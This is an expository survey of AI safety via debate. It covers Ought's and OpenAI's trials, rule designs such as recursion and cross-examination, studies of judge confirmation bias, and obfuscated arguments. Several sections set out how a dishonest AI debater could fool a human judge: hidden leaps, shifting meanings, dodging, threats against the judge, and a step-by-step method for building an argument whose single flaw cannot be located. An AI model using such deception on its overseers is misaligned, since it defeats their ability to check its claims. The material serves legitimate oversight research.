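If the two sides disagree about a rebuttal, they can continue the debate on that point alone, with a new character allowance. In the invented example, the honest debater lists nine facts in 180 characters, the dishonest debater disputes one, and the honest debater quotes 100 characters to prove it. The judge reads 280 characters from the honest side instead of 900.

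This saves characters only if the dishonest debater disputes just one fact. If it could dispute all nine in turn, the total would be 1,080 characters, more than quoting everything at the start. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a tree of questions that could branch without limit, which grew to 42 subquestions and ran for over two months without a verdict. Under the single-path rule that Ought adopted in response, the dishonest debater would have to concede eight of the nine facts, which alone bring the judge down to about 14%.

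Concessions also bind the honest debater. Suppose the dishonest debater lists nine false claims. The honest debater can dispute only one, and if the other eight then counted as true, the judge would accept most of the false claims. Recursion is therefore safe only with the one-flaw rule, under which a debater who loses on the disputed claim loses the whole list. But an honest debater who gets one claim in nine wrong can then lose the whole list too.

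The dishonest debater can also concede all nine facts but deny that together they prove much. The honest debater then has no further quote to show. The judge has to weigh nine weak hints against one vivid quote in a single step, and a longer rebuttal does not make that step easier.

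## Why do complex steps mislead a judge?

A judge can have all the relevant facts and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. This happened with a false claim in Ought's experiment about a film banned in China. Slightly simplified, the argument looked like this:

```
ROOT CLAIM   The reviewer is glad that the film's political message
             spread around the world although China banned the film.
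 |
 |-- SUBCLAIM A   The reviewer stresses the film's political message
 |                about Chinese history.
 |
 |-- SUBCLAIM B   The reviewer stresses the film's criticism of
 |                Chinese Communism.
 |
 |-- SUBCLAIM C   The reviewer describes the political controversy
 |                that greeted the film.
 |
 |-- SUBCLAIM D   The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading
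                  despite the ban.
```

Judges had to say how likely the root claim was if all four subclaims were true. The subclaims don't settle whether the root claim is true, because none of them connects the excitement in D with the politics in A and B. A person can be excited that a film is spreading without caring about its politics, and this reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history.

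A judge who checks the root claim part by part can easily miss the gap, because every part appears somewhere in the subclaims. The political message is in subclaim A, the ban and the film's spread are in subclaim D, and excitement is close to gladness. To notice the gap, the judge has to ask exactly what pleases the reviewer.

The other expert could only quote, and so could not point out the gap. Even a line praising the film's artistry would not have contradicted any of the subclaims, since a reviewer can welcome both a film's artistry and its politics. The form of the question probably contributed too. A judge who noticed the gap could still reasonably answer 60%, because a reviewer who dwells on a film's politics may well be glad to see them spread. Asking whether the subclaims establish the root claim might have drawn more attention to the gap.

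Adding a fifth subclaim, "The film's politics are what excites the reviewer," would expose the fault. The step to the root would then be sound, and the fault would lie in the new subclaim, which would need its own supporting quote. A line about the film's artistry would count directly against that subclaim. But a dishonest expert gains nothing by adding it, so someone else has to demand it.

### Four kinds of difficulty

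Ought used "complexity" for several difficulties that call for different remedies.

| Difficulty | What the judge has to notice | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden leap | Each part of the claim has support, but the parts do not combine | Excitement about a film passes for excitement about its politics | Make the debater state the link as a subclaim |
| Missing evidence | One part of the claim has no support | No quote about the "high-school activists" mentions a school | Check the claim part by part |
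| Fine wording | A small change of words changes what would make the claim true | A film can show progressive characters without taking a progressive stance | Agree on the meaning of terms first |
| Weighing | Evidence and rebuttal both matter, and one is stronger | Nine weak hints stand against one vivid quote | Practice in judging strength |

The kinds of fault overlap, and Ought described the one in the China argument as both an unjustified leap and missing evidence. The distinction still matters for choosing a remedy, because a judge with a checklist would probably catch the missing school but would still accept the China argument.

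Splitting a step can even make weighing the evidence harder. If nine judges each see one hint, none of them sees how much the hints prove together. Whoever combines their answers also has to know which hints overlap, such as "she has graduated" and "she has a job". In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper on automating AI safety research, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) argue more generally that debate and similar methods may fail because nobody has a good way of combining correlated evidence.

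### One hard step or five easier ones

An invented calculation shows what splitting a complex step can gain. Suppose judges wrongly accept the step 40% of the time when it is flawed and wrongly reject it 10% of the time when it is sound. The designer replaces it with five simpler steps, each with error rates of 10% and 5% respectively. The judges err independently, and a false claim has exactly one flawed step.

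Under the weakest-link rule, the false claim passes only if judges miss the flaw and also approve the four sound steps:

0.10 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.08

A true claim needs approval for all five steps:

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

If splitting leaves the flawed step as hard as before, the false claim passes more often:

0.40 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.33

| Arrangement | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
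| One complex step | 40% | 90% | 50 points |
| Five steps, flaw easier to see | 8% | 77% | 69 points |
| Five steps, flaw as hard as before | 33% | 77% | 45 points |

Judges in the last row are no better at seeing the flaw than those in the first. False positives drop from 40% to 33% only because judges wrongly reject some sound steps, which makes them reject more true claims too. If the verdicts serve as rewards, the gap in reward between true and false claims is smaller than before the split. With these numbers, splitting widens the gap only if judges accept the flawed step less than about 34% of the time.

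The debater who writes the tree decides how difficult each step is. In the China argument, a dishonest expert could add four easy steps about the film's reception and leave the whole leap in the fifth. The expert could also spread the leap over all five steps, so that each stretches the truth a little. If judges accept each small stretch 90% of the time, they accept the false claim 59% of the time, more often than with a single complex step.

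Training rewards such tricks when they work. Bowkis and colleagues warn that when people optimize AI systems against human review, the remaining mistakes tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

### When more judges help

Several judges can vote on each step. If they err independently, the majority is wrong this often:

| Error rate of one judge | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
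|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | Under 0.001% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% |

Voting therefore magnifies whatever tendency the judges already have. A panel will almost never accept a flawed step that fools one judge in ten, but the more judges it has, the more likely it is to accept one that fools most people. In the five-step example, giving each step a panel of five raises the share of true claims accepted from 77% to 99%. If the flaw is easy to see, the share of false claims accepted falls from 8% to under 1%. If the flaw is as hard to see as before, false claims still pass 32% of the time.

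An average error rate can also hide errors that judges share. A 40% rate could mean that two in five judges miss any given flawed step, or that every judge misses the same 40% of flawed steps and catches the rest. In the second case, the panel's error rate stays at 40% however many judges vote.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) sets out what a debate-based procedure must achieve when its human judges make both random and systematic errors. The procedure can overcome random errors by asking people enough times, but it must also withstand systematic ones. In the comments, Wei Dai asked how anyone would decide what error rate to assume.

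A stricter voting rule can work where a majority fails. If all five judges must approve each step, a flawed step that fools 60% of people passes only 8% of the time. But a sound step that each judge rejects 5% of the time passes only 77% of the time, and a sound tree with five such steps passes only 28% of the time. Ought's highest-scoring setting had the same drawback.

### Judges who lean towards belief

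The judges in Ought's experiment tended to believe what they read, so their errors did not simply cancel out. People checking answers from AI systems showed a similar tendency in two studies of confirmation bias, which means favouring information that fits what one already believes.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) first gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Participants chose an answer, questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then answered again. They knew the model was usually right. It had correctly answered three of each person's four questions when the researchers asked it directly.

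After the conversation, participants were right 71% of the time, up from about 55%. They would have scored 75% by copying the model's original answers. Talking to the model multiplied the odds people gave its answer by about 4.5 on average when that answer was right, and still more than doubled them when it was wrong.

Each person answered one question that the model had got wrong, and only 72 of the 192 people got it right, an error rate of 62.5%. If that rate were the same for every question and people erred independently, a majority vote of five people would be wrong 72% of the time, which is worse than asking one person. The questions surely differed in difficulty, so the real effect of voting could be smaller or larger.

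Half the participants also read arguments that the model had written for both answers, much like a debate with one turn each. This did not significantly raise their overall accuracy, but it made them move less towards the model's answer, and they did better when that answer was wrong. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, so it is only modest evidence that hearing the other side protects a judge.

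In the second study, 106 freelancers each judged 48 answers written by GPT-4, three-quarters of which were correct. They spent about 20 minutes per question researching online, and half of them also received GPT-4's list of points to check. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it, again no better than accepting every answer. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

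Both studies had people judge whole answers, and neither varied the complexity of a step, so neither measured the failure that Ought described. But they suggest why a complex step would favour the side that wrote it. Recchia and colleagues cite a review that found people rely too readily on automated advice, especially when their mental load is high. A judge struggling with a step may well rely on the argument already on the page.

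The judges may also be less capable than the studies suggest. In 20 of the 72 successes, GPT-3.5 itself argued for the right answer during the conversation and stuck to it. Many of the other successes came from catching the model in contradictions, which a competent deceiver could avoid.

### Bad checks and badly performed checks

A check can miss a false claim because it would pass the claim even when done perfectly, or because the person doing it makes a mistake. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) puts a separate limit on each kind of failure. In its setting, one AI system defends a claim and a person checks details, with no opposing debater.

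Let q be the highest chance that a correctly performed check passes a false claim, and c the lowest chance that the person performs the check correctly. In the worst case every bungled check passes, so a false claim passes with probability at most

1 − c(1 − q)

The main example is an organizer who checks a conference schedule for conflicts. The schedule must meet 100 requirements, and the organizer checks one at random each time. If the schedule fails only one requirement, even an organizer who makes no mistakes will miss the failure in 99 of 100 checks. An organizer who performs checks correctly 90% of the time needs more than 300 passed checks to bring the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%.

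The two numbers correspond closely to the two failures in Ought's experiment. A rebuttal that is too short makes q high, and a complex step makes c low. Invented values show how they interact:

| | Judge often errs (c = 0.6) | Judge never errs (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal too short (q = 0.3) | 58% | 30% |
| Rebuttal long enough (q = 0) | 40% | 0% |

Wrong acceptance falls from 58% to 40% if a designer only lengthens the rebuttal, and to 30% if they only simplify the step. Most of Ought's false positives had both a short rebuttal and a complex step, so fixing only one could have left many of them in place. A longer rebuttal may also lower c, because the judge has more to keep in mind.

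Zhang and colleagues also offer an illustrative formula in which c shrinks exponentially as the mental load of a check grows. Suppose a complex step has c = 0.6, and five simpler steps share its load equally. If effort is not a constraint, each simpler step has c = 0.6^(1/5), or about 0.90. The judge of the flawed step then misses the flaw about 10% of the time, as in the earlier example. But a true claim may need all five judges to perform correctly, and the chance of that is 0.90⁵, or about 60%, the same as for the single complex step.

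By this formula, splitting helps true claims only if it reduces the total load. Splitting could easily increase the load, since each judge has to understand some of the same background. If the judges also share a fixed amount of time, each step gets less attention.

Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which small checks meet a 5% error target that a larger check misses. A person must verify the product of two matrices (tables of numbers), either by multiplying them directly or by running five quick random tests, each of which detects a wrong product at least half the time. Under the assumed loads, the upper limit on the chance of accepting a wrong product is 6.2% for direct multiplication and 3.3% for the five tests. Direct multiplication also met the target when they halved its assumed load.

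That advantage does not carry over directly to a claim tree. Each random test can expose any error in the product, so five tests give five chances to catch an error. In a tree with one flawed step, only the judges of that step can catch the flaw, and the other judges only add chances to reject a true claim.

The researchers tested no people, and they say that reliable human performance remains unproven. Instead, they ran simulations in which one AI model questioned another. When Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 on graduate-level science problems, Haiku accepted 67% of correct first answers and 15% of wrong ones without a revision. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of correct answers and 32% of wrong ones. This fits the idea that a judge's verdict carries little information once the material is too hard, though the two tests also differ in other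 ways. With a stronger pair of models, the questioner still accepted 74% of correct answers and 37% of wrong ones on the harder test.

### Should debate be designed around the judge's mistakes?

Much of the theory of debate assumes a judge with limited time who never approves a false conclusion from true subclaims. The China argument breaks that assumption if its subclaims were true, as they appear to have been. Abram Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* starts instead from a judge whom the opening statement can easily fool. In his example, the judge has to choose the shortest route for a travelling salesman but approves any route that an AI system describes as "democratic" or "peaceful", without checking the distance. Demski wanted the later turns to correct these mistakes, whereas in the usual theory they let the judge settle larger questions.

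His proposal depends on every bad argument having a defeater, his term for an explanation that would show the judge why the argument is bad. A defeater can itself be a bad argument, and must then have a defeater of its own. One commenter replied that a simple description of a flaw is not enough, because the judge must also see that the description fits the argument. A judge who could not follow a complex step might have the same trouble with the objection to it.

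Demski's judge scores each turn separately. A debater who seems to refute the previous statement gains one point, and the opponent loses two. Either side may concede. If the opponent lost only one point, a debater who had run out of honest replies could lie without risking a net loss, since the point gained by a convincing lie would offset the point lost if the other side exposed it. With a two-point loss, lying raises the debater's expected score only if the chance of exposure is below one half.

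Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that the larger penalty also deters honest debaters. Suppose the first debater lies. The second can gain a point by exposing the lie, but loses two if the first then answers with another convincing lie. If that is more likely than not, the second debater is better off conceding, and the original lie goes unchallenged. Demski agreed that this was a serious problem.

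Shah's broader objection applies to any scoring rule. If every statement, honest or dishonest, has a reply that convinces the judge, nothing in the debate distinguishes honesty from dishonesty, and no scoring rule can make honesty the only stable strategy. A rule can do so only if some honest arguments leave the opponent without a convincing reply. But if honest debaters can reach such arguments before the debate ends, ordinary win-or-lose scoring also rewards honesty, and Demski's unequal points are unnecessary.

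Demski conceded that he had little argument for the unequal points. He suggested instead that convincing lies might exist for every question but be harder to find during training than honest replies, and admitted that it would be hard to become confident of this. Shah withdrew his claim that Demski's assumption leads back to the standard theory, in which every correct answer has a claim tree that a person can check step by step.

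In the exchange, Demski's diagnosis holds up better than his remedy. Debate can correct a fallible judge only if false objections to true claims don't convince that judge too often, and neither of them had data on how often they do. Ought's results are a small hint, since nearly all its judges believed some true claims despite the rebuttal quotes. But the experts who picked those quotes had no training in misleading people.

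### Simpler steps, larger trees and better judges

Simpler steps are the most promising of Ought's remedies for hidden leaps, provided the rules force the debater to state the missing link. Limiting the length of steps alone would not do this, because the leap in the China argument takes only a few words. The opponent knows where the argument is weak, so they can say better than the designer which link needs its own subclaim.

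Simpler steps make the tree larger, which is mostly a drawback. For 90% of true claims to survive a tree of 20 steps, judges must approve each sound step about 99.5% of the time. Panels can achieve that if individual judges are usually right and err independently. Otherwise the designer has to use a method, such as recursion, that doesn't require judging every step.

Practice with feedback could help judges recognize the kinds of flaw they practise on, but the evidence is thin. Recchia and colleagues gave participants in their first study a tutorial on questioning strategies that had seemed to work in earlier research. Those participants still did worse than the model alone, and telling some of them about a possible bonus made no significant difference. However, nobody received feedback on individual mistakes during the task, so the study did not test what Ought had proposed. Practising on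 flaws invented by people also might not prepare judges for AI errors, which Bowkis and colleagues expect not to resemble human ones.

Screening people by general ability looks unlikely to help much. In the first confirmation-bias study, accuracy correlated at 0.25 with a test of numeracy, which accounts for only about 6% of the variation between people, and at 0.15 with a test of formal reasoning. It did not correlate significantly with two other reasoning tests. In the second study, the researchers recruited freelancers who had already completed a smaller version of the task conscientiously, but these freelancers still did no better than if they had accepted every answer.

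A more direct method would be to insert steps with known flaws into the arguments judges review and keep the judges who catch them. The designer would have to score judges on each kind of flaw separately, because a judge with a good average could still miss the one kind that a trained debater would learn to use.

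## Which rules of debate help, and against which failure?

Nobody answered the rebuttals in Ought's experiment, so it could not show whether a real exchange would have exposed the hidden leaps and missing evidence. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI ran such exchanges with people in every role. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*, which require careful thought but little mathematics. In one puzzle, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water, and the question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts.

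Both debaters understood the physics much better than the judge, who was like a person supervising an AI system that knows more than they do. One debater argued honestly for the right answer, and the other argued for a wrong one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Such a high target meant that honesty would need a clear advantage, and it let the team see quickly whether a set of rules was working.

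### Why free-form debate failed

At first, debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, with no other structure. The team planned to have workers from the online marketplace Mechanical Turk judge the transcripts, but such workers tend to rush, so the team switched to smart, motivated judges who could interact with the debaters. Even when these judges spent about an hour on a debate, the results were unreliable.

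A dishonest debater could often keep the discussion away from the weak part of their argument. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the ice had frozen with uneven density. The dishonest side pretended not to understand, then changed the subject by asking a new question. Judges struggled to track which objections the debaters had answered.

Dishonest debaters could also break the problem down in a misleading way and then make only true statements within that framework. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they had to spend the debate attacking the framework than when they could present their own case.

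Paying closer attention would not solve all of the judge's problems. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes compares the judge to someone listening to two physicists who each say the other has made a mistake. The physicists can tell which alleged mistake to examine, but a listener who knows no physics can't. Many of the team's rules are meant to use the debaters' knowledge.

The table lists the main rules, including some the team added in 2020. The last two columns show whether each rule addresses the failures from Ought's experiment.

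| What went wrong | Rule | Stretches a small rebuttal budget? | Simplifies the judge's step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters dodged questions about weak points | Both sides list short claims, and the next round covers one disputed claim | Yes | Yes |
| True claims suggested a false conclusion | Debaters can also dispute whether the claims support the answer | Yes | Sometimes |
| A word changed its meaning between rounds | Debaters can question a saved copy of the opponent | Yes | Yes |
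| Debaters kept returning to a pointless question | Choosing the next topic costs points | Only by saving turns | No |
| Overconfident answers beat accurate ones | Debaters earn points for accurate probabilities | No | No |
| Honest debaters doubted two claims together but neither one alone | Debaters rate each claim assuming the opponent's earlier ones | No | No |

### Narrowing the debate to one claim

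Under the 2019 rules, both debaters write at the same time. Each supports their position with two to four claims, and the whole argument must fit into 250 characters. Each then has another 250 characters for objections. The other side can concede an objection or challenge it, and the next round is about one of the challenged objections. When no challenged objections are left, or the debate reaches its maximum depth, the judge decides who won the last round, and that debater wins the whole debate.

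Because both sides present a case at the same time, neither can set the terms first. Evading a disputed point is also less useful, since the next round is about that point anyway. Each round gives debaters a new character allowance for a narrower question, and the judge can concentrate on the last round. Debaters can save more space by numbering a phrase and citing the number.

Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest. A judge can then accept anything both debaters agree on, and rule against a debater whom the evidence shows to be lying, without weighing the two cases as a whole. The team thought this might cause a problem in training. If judges reliably reward only perfect honesty, a model that becomes somewhat more honest may get no more reward than before, and so may never learn to be fully honest.

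By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano had judges choose the better of two answers to a question rather than decide whether a claim was true. They did this because a statement such as "the king of France is bald" is hard to call either true or false. The rule also lets a cautious answer beat an overconfident one. But asking which answer is "better" can lead debaters to argue about the consequences of the verdict. Barnes told Filan that in American policy debate, teams sometimes argue that the judge has an ethical duty to vote for them.

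### True claims with a misleading implication

If debaters can only dispute individual claims, a dishonest debater can make claims that are all true but do not support the conclusion. Ought's argument about the film banned in China seems to have worked this way. The 2019 rules already allowed objections to an argument's structure. The 2020 rules added a standing question to every round: given the questions and answers in this round, which answer is better? An honest debater can choose this question as the topic of the next round.

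In the China argument, the honest side could have written: "The reviewer is excited by the film's artistry. No claim links that excitement to its politics." It would then have had more room to defend the objection in the next round. This rule fits Ought's findings best, since missing evidence was one of the two most common causes of its false positives.

The judge still has to follow the objection, so the rule simplifies the step only if the debaters can split their disagreement about the inference into claims that are easier to check.

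### Words that change meaning

The character limits caused a new problem, because 250 characters are rarely enough to define an unfamiliar concept precisely. In the ice debates, "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with its air bubble. One dishonest argument was that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. The ice alone does displace more water, but the total displacement does not increase.

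The dishonest side could say it had meant only the ice if the honest side disputed the displacement, and the ice and the air if the honest side disputed the spill. A judge who looked at only one of these disputes would not see the change in meaning. The honest debater could try to explain it, but the explanation was long and hard to follow, so ambiguity caused both of Ought's failures.

The team's solution was cross-examination. Whenever an AI debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater. The opponent can later ask that copy a question of up to 200 characters, and it answers within the same limit. The copy has no access to the later debate, so it can't adjust its meaning to suit what was said since. If it commits to one meaning, the honest debater can attack the part of the argument that is false under that meaning. If its answers vary, the honest debater can quote the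 contradiction.

The rules allow a debater to repeat a question about ten times and show the judge only the most useful answer. A copy of a debater that chose between two meanings at random would contradict itself within ten answers 99.8% of the time. The judge needs to read only what the debaters quote from the questioning. However, a dishonest debater can quote just as selectively. If an honest debater gave a careless answer one time in a hundred, ten attempts would produce at least one about 10% of the time.

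The theory behind cross-examination also assumes that each debater can predict the other's answers, because both are copies of one model and share its internal computations. Barnes and colleagues worried that this could make training unstable. A dishonest debater would do best if its answers matched those of its own copies but its opponent, which is also a copy, could not predict them. They thought the game probably has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies where neither side could do better by changing only its own.

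### One debate from question to verdict

An invented example shows how recursion and cross-examination work together. A judge must decide whether a bakery made more profit in 2025 than in 2024. The bakery's accounts are too long for the judge to read, but the judge can check single lines. Profit fell because bread sales rose by £8,000 but the cost of making bread rose by £12,000.

The dishonest debater answers yes and claims that income from bread rose by £8,000 and that income from cakes did not change. "Income" could mean sales, or what is left after costs. The honest debater asks a copy of the dishonest debater, saved when it made the claims, which it meant, and the copy answers "after costs". The first claim is therefore false, and the honest debater chooses it for the next round.

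| Stage | What the judge would read if the debate stopped here | What the judge would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | The profit question, both answers, the claims about bread and cakes, and the objections to them | Whether the claims are true and show a higher profit |
| Cross-examination | Nothing new, since neither side has quoted the answer yet | The same as in round 1 |
| Round 2 | Did income from bread rise by £8,000? The dishonest side says that sales rose by £8,000 and costs did not change. The honest side quotes "after costs" and says that costs rose. | Whether the cost of bread changed |
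| Round 3 | Did the cost of bread change? The honest side quotes two lines from the accounts, £30,000 for 2024 and £42,000 for 2025. | Whether the two figures differ |

The judge decides once, after round 3, and can look back at earlier rounds. The dishonest debater loses the whole debate, even though the statement about sales was true. (The table leaves out the honest side's own case in round 1.)

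If the copy had answered "before costs", the claim about bread would have been true. The honest debater would then have chosen the standing question and argued that higher sales do not show a higher profit. Without cross-examination, the dishonest debater could have waited to see which point the honest debater attacked, then picked the meaning that defended that point.

### Paying to choose the topic

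Someone has to choose which disagreement the next round will cover. The 2019 rules gave this choice to the dishonest debater as a cautious test. The team also considered choosing at random between the two debaters' proposals, but a dishonest debater could then keep proposing the same question, and the debate might never reach a claim the judge could understand.

Barnes and Christiano therefore required debaters to give up a small part of their score to pick the next topic. After each round, both debaters say whether they will do so. If only one will, that debater picks. If both will, chance decides between them, and if neither will, the debate ends. Honest debaters who know where the flaw is can recover the lost points by winning, but dishonest debaters who search a sound argument for a flaw keep losing points without finding one.

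The penalty for each choice has to suit the length of the debate. If a win is worth 1 point, a draw is worth 0.5, and each choice deducts 0.02, an honest debater who wins after twenty choices ends up with 0.60. With a penalty of 0.03, the same debater ends up with 0.40 and would have done better to accept a draw at the start.

Payments may not stop a losing debater from forcing a draw, which Barnes considered as serious a danger as a dishonest win. At the lower price, a dishonest debater who could force a draw with one payment would get 0.48 instead of nothing. The honest debater would get 0.50, so training would still favour honesty, but only slightly.

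### Scoring stated probabilities

Debaters are often uncertain, and simply rewarding the answer that turns out closer to the truth encourages overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. The claim is true in 98 of 100 such cases, and in those 98 the dishonest debater's answer looks better.

Barnes and Christiano switched to a proper scoring rule, under which debaters get the highest average score by stating the probability they believe. One such rule scores each debater by the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the answer that turned out to be correct. In the example, the dishonest debater is ahead by 0.02 points in each of the 98 cases where the claim is true but behind by 5.3 in each of the two where it is false. On average, the honest debater leads by about 0.09 points per case. That lead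 comes entirely from the false claims, so the judge has to recognize enough of them for the honest debater to come out ahead.

Another rule is meant for claims that depend on each other. Under this rule, debaters rate how likely each claim is, assuming the opponent's earlier claims are true. Suppose the dishonest debater makes claims A and B, which together would refute the right answer. The honest debater is sure that at least one is false but does not know which. Without the rule, rating each at 50% would suggest a 25% chance that both are true. With it, the honest debater can rate A at 50% and B at 0%, which correctly implies that they cannot both be true.

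Both rules let honest debaters express uncertainty without losing points unfairly. They still have to convince the judge that their probabilities are right.

### Practical measures for human trials

Judges recruited through Positly, an online recruitment service, often judged poorly, apparently in part because they were inattentive or reasoned badly. The team added a short screening test that accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong. The physics condition kept the debate problems difficult for the judges. Screening should make a judge more likely to carry out a simple check correctly, but it doesn't change the rebuttal budget or the complexity of a step. Barnes and Christiano don't report how much it helped.

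Some puzzles were ambiguous, so the team added a "question-definer" who told the debaters what a puzzle meant. This person knew about as much physics as a judge and saw neither the debate nor the solution, but could read similar puzzles to learn which simplifications were normal. Debaters then had less reason to use their limited space arguing about the question's wording. The question-definer did not simplify the physics or settle what the debaters meant by their own words.

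Cross-examination needed a substitute for saved copies of a debater, since people can't be copied. In one version, a debater surprised by an answer could restart the debate from the original statement. This required good faith, because a losing debater could keep restarting.

Another version used teams of two. In the 2019 proposal, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate also answered the question. The challenger's teammate then tried to guess which answer came from the less-informed teammate, and a correct guess won the debate. A commenter pointed out that a debater who expected to lose could demand this test and win half the time by luck. The December 2020 version had no guessing, and the less-informed teammate answered the cross-examination alone.

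### How informal the evidence was

Neither write-up reports how many debates the team ran or how often judges chose the right answer, so it is unclear whether any version of the rules reached the 90% target. The team mostly held debates internally, with Barnes playing both sides in at least one, then looked for failures and changed the rules. This is a reasonable way to find loopholes, since one bad debate can reveal one, but it does not measure how well the repaired rules work. The team also did not compare debates with and without each rule.

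Barnes and colleagues wrote that cross-examination seemed promising in several practical examples, but they had not tested the team version. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* (August 2020), Barnes invited people skilled at argument and deception to try to beat trained honest debaters. Screened judges would have five minutes to judge the final round. She planned to start with a small pilot, but the December update gives no win rates. In 2021 she told Filan that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for the work.

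The researchers had also assumed that judges would follow their instructions. Barnes worried that a debater might persuade a judge to ignore them, for example by threatening terrible suffering if the judge voted the other way. None of the rules prevents this directly, though short statements may leave less room for manipulation.

Researchers have still not settled which rules work best. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a forum post from May 2026, describes the details of debate rules as less explored than the general idea of debate, and suggests borrowing from competitive debate.

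Recursion and cross-examination also work only if the honest debater can tell which part of the opposing argument is false. In the physics debates, dishonest debaters found ways to build arguments in which the honest debater couldn't identify the false part.

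## What if the honest debater cannot find the flaw either?

Barnes and Christiano call an argument obfuscated when it has many steps and a conclusion both debaters know is false, but neither can tell which step is wrong. The honest debater can only say that a mistake must exist somewhere and that any given step has a small chance of containing it.

In late 2019, Barnes and colleagues had already encountered this problem in arguments too big for either debater to understand. Their rules treated an argument as correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it, so a dishonest debater could win with a very large argument that was only slightly wrong.

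### Too little computation, not too few words

Ought's expert knew why the claim about high-school activists was false but had no room to show it. When an argument is obfuscated, the honest debater could be unsure what to write even with unlimited room.

| | Rebuttal budget too small | Obfuscated argument |
|---|---|---|
| What the honest debater knows | Which step is wrong, and why | Only that the conclusion is wrong |
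| What the honest debater lacks | Room to show the judge | Computation to find the faulty step |
| Effect of a longer rebuttal | Can reverse the verdict | None, unless the debater can also search more steps |

### One false claim among a million

Barnes and Christiano show in formal logic how someone can build a flawed argument without knowing where the flaw is. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater chooses a claim A that, as far as either debater can tell, has a 50% chance of being true. The dishonest debater then asserts A and "A implies F", which together would prove F.

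In logic, "A implies F" is false only when A is true and F is false. Since F is false, either A or "A implies F" must be false, but not both. Each is equally likely to be the false one.

The debater now defends each assertion with two more, using new claims B and C that also have a 50% chance of being true:

```
F  (false)
 |
 |-- A
 |    |-- B implies A
 |    |-- (B implies A) implies A
 |
 |-- A implies F
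      |-- C implies (A implies F)
      |-- (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F)
```

If A is true, both claims beneath it are true. If A is false, exactly one of them is false, and B determines which. The same holds on the other branch, with C in place of B. The bottom row therefore always contains exactly one false claim:

| A | B or C | The only false claim in the bottom row |
|---|---|---|
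| False | B is true | B implies A |
| False | B is false | (B implies A) implies A |
| True | C is true | C implies (A implies F) |
| True | C is false | (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F) |

Each of the four claims has a 25% chance of being the false one. After d levels, the bottom row has 2^d claims, called leaves, and each is equally likely to be false. With 20 levels there are 1,048,576 leaves, so any particular leaf has about a one in a million chance of being the false one.

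The awkward formulas in the bottom row keep the number of false leaves at one. If the debater defended A with the simpler pair "B" and "B implies A", B could be false even when A was true, which would add a second flaw. Repeating this pair over many levels would make about a third of the leaves false, so a judge who checked a few at random would soon find one.

In a recursive debate, the dishonest debater can create an argument with a million leaves by making only two claims per round, or 40 over 20 rounds. The honest debater has to pick one of the two to dispute in each round, and reaches the false leaf in about one in a million debates. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, likewise says that the opponent can do no better than guess. Penalizing debaters for choosing the topic puts the honest debater at a further disadvantage here, because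 they take the penalty in every round for almost no chance of winning.

Factored evaluation would reach the false leaf, but only if people judged all of the million or so leaves.

Barnes and Christiano also describe how to use this strategy in ordinary language, since people don't argue in nested implications. The dishonest debater looks for a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer if the judge assumes it. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, then repeats the process on these new claims. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected many false claims to assume, which make a false conclusion easy to support.

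### The RSA-2048 example

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two large primes. Finding those primes is extremely hard, but a quick test can show that the number is not prime. In the example, two debaters disagree about whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself.

The honest debater reports that a test found RSA-2048 not to be prime, and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but the dishonest debater has chosen X so that, as far as either side can tell, both are equally likely to be false.

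Either prime would be a sufficient rebuttal. Each has about 309 digits, which would fit into the 350 characters that OpenAI's debaters had for each statement in their early free-form debates, and a computer could confirm it with one division. The honest debater lacks only the computation to find one. A debater who always knew which claim to dispute could factor the number by halving the range for about a thousand rounds.

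The honest debater can still say that one of the two claims must be wrong, because the primality test settles the question. But the dishonest debater can likewise insist that the proof of the test contains a mistake too hard to find.

Barnes and Christiano did not believe that this example would defeat debate. The two arguments look very different, and the honest debater might convince the judge that finding a mistake in the proof would be much easier than factoring the number. If so, an opponent's failure to find a mistake would be good evidence that the proof is sound, while the judge would learn little from a failure to find a factor. One reader also asked why the judge could not check the whole honest proof. Barnes and Christiano meant the example as a simple illustration and expected practical cases to be less clear-cut. They mentioned incorrect mathematical proofs that people believed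 for years.

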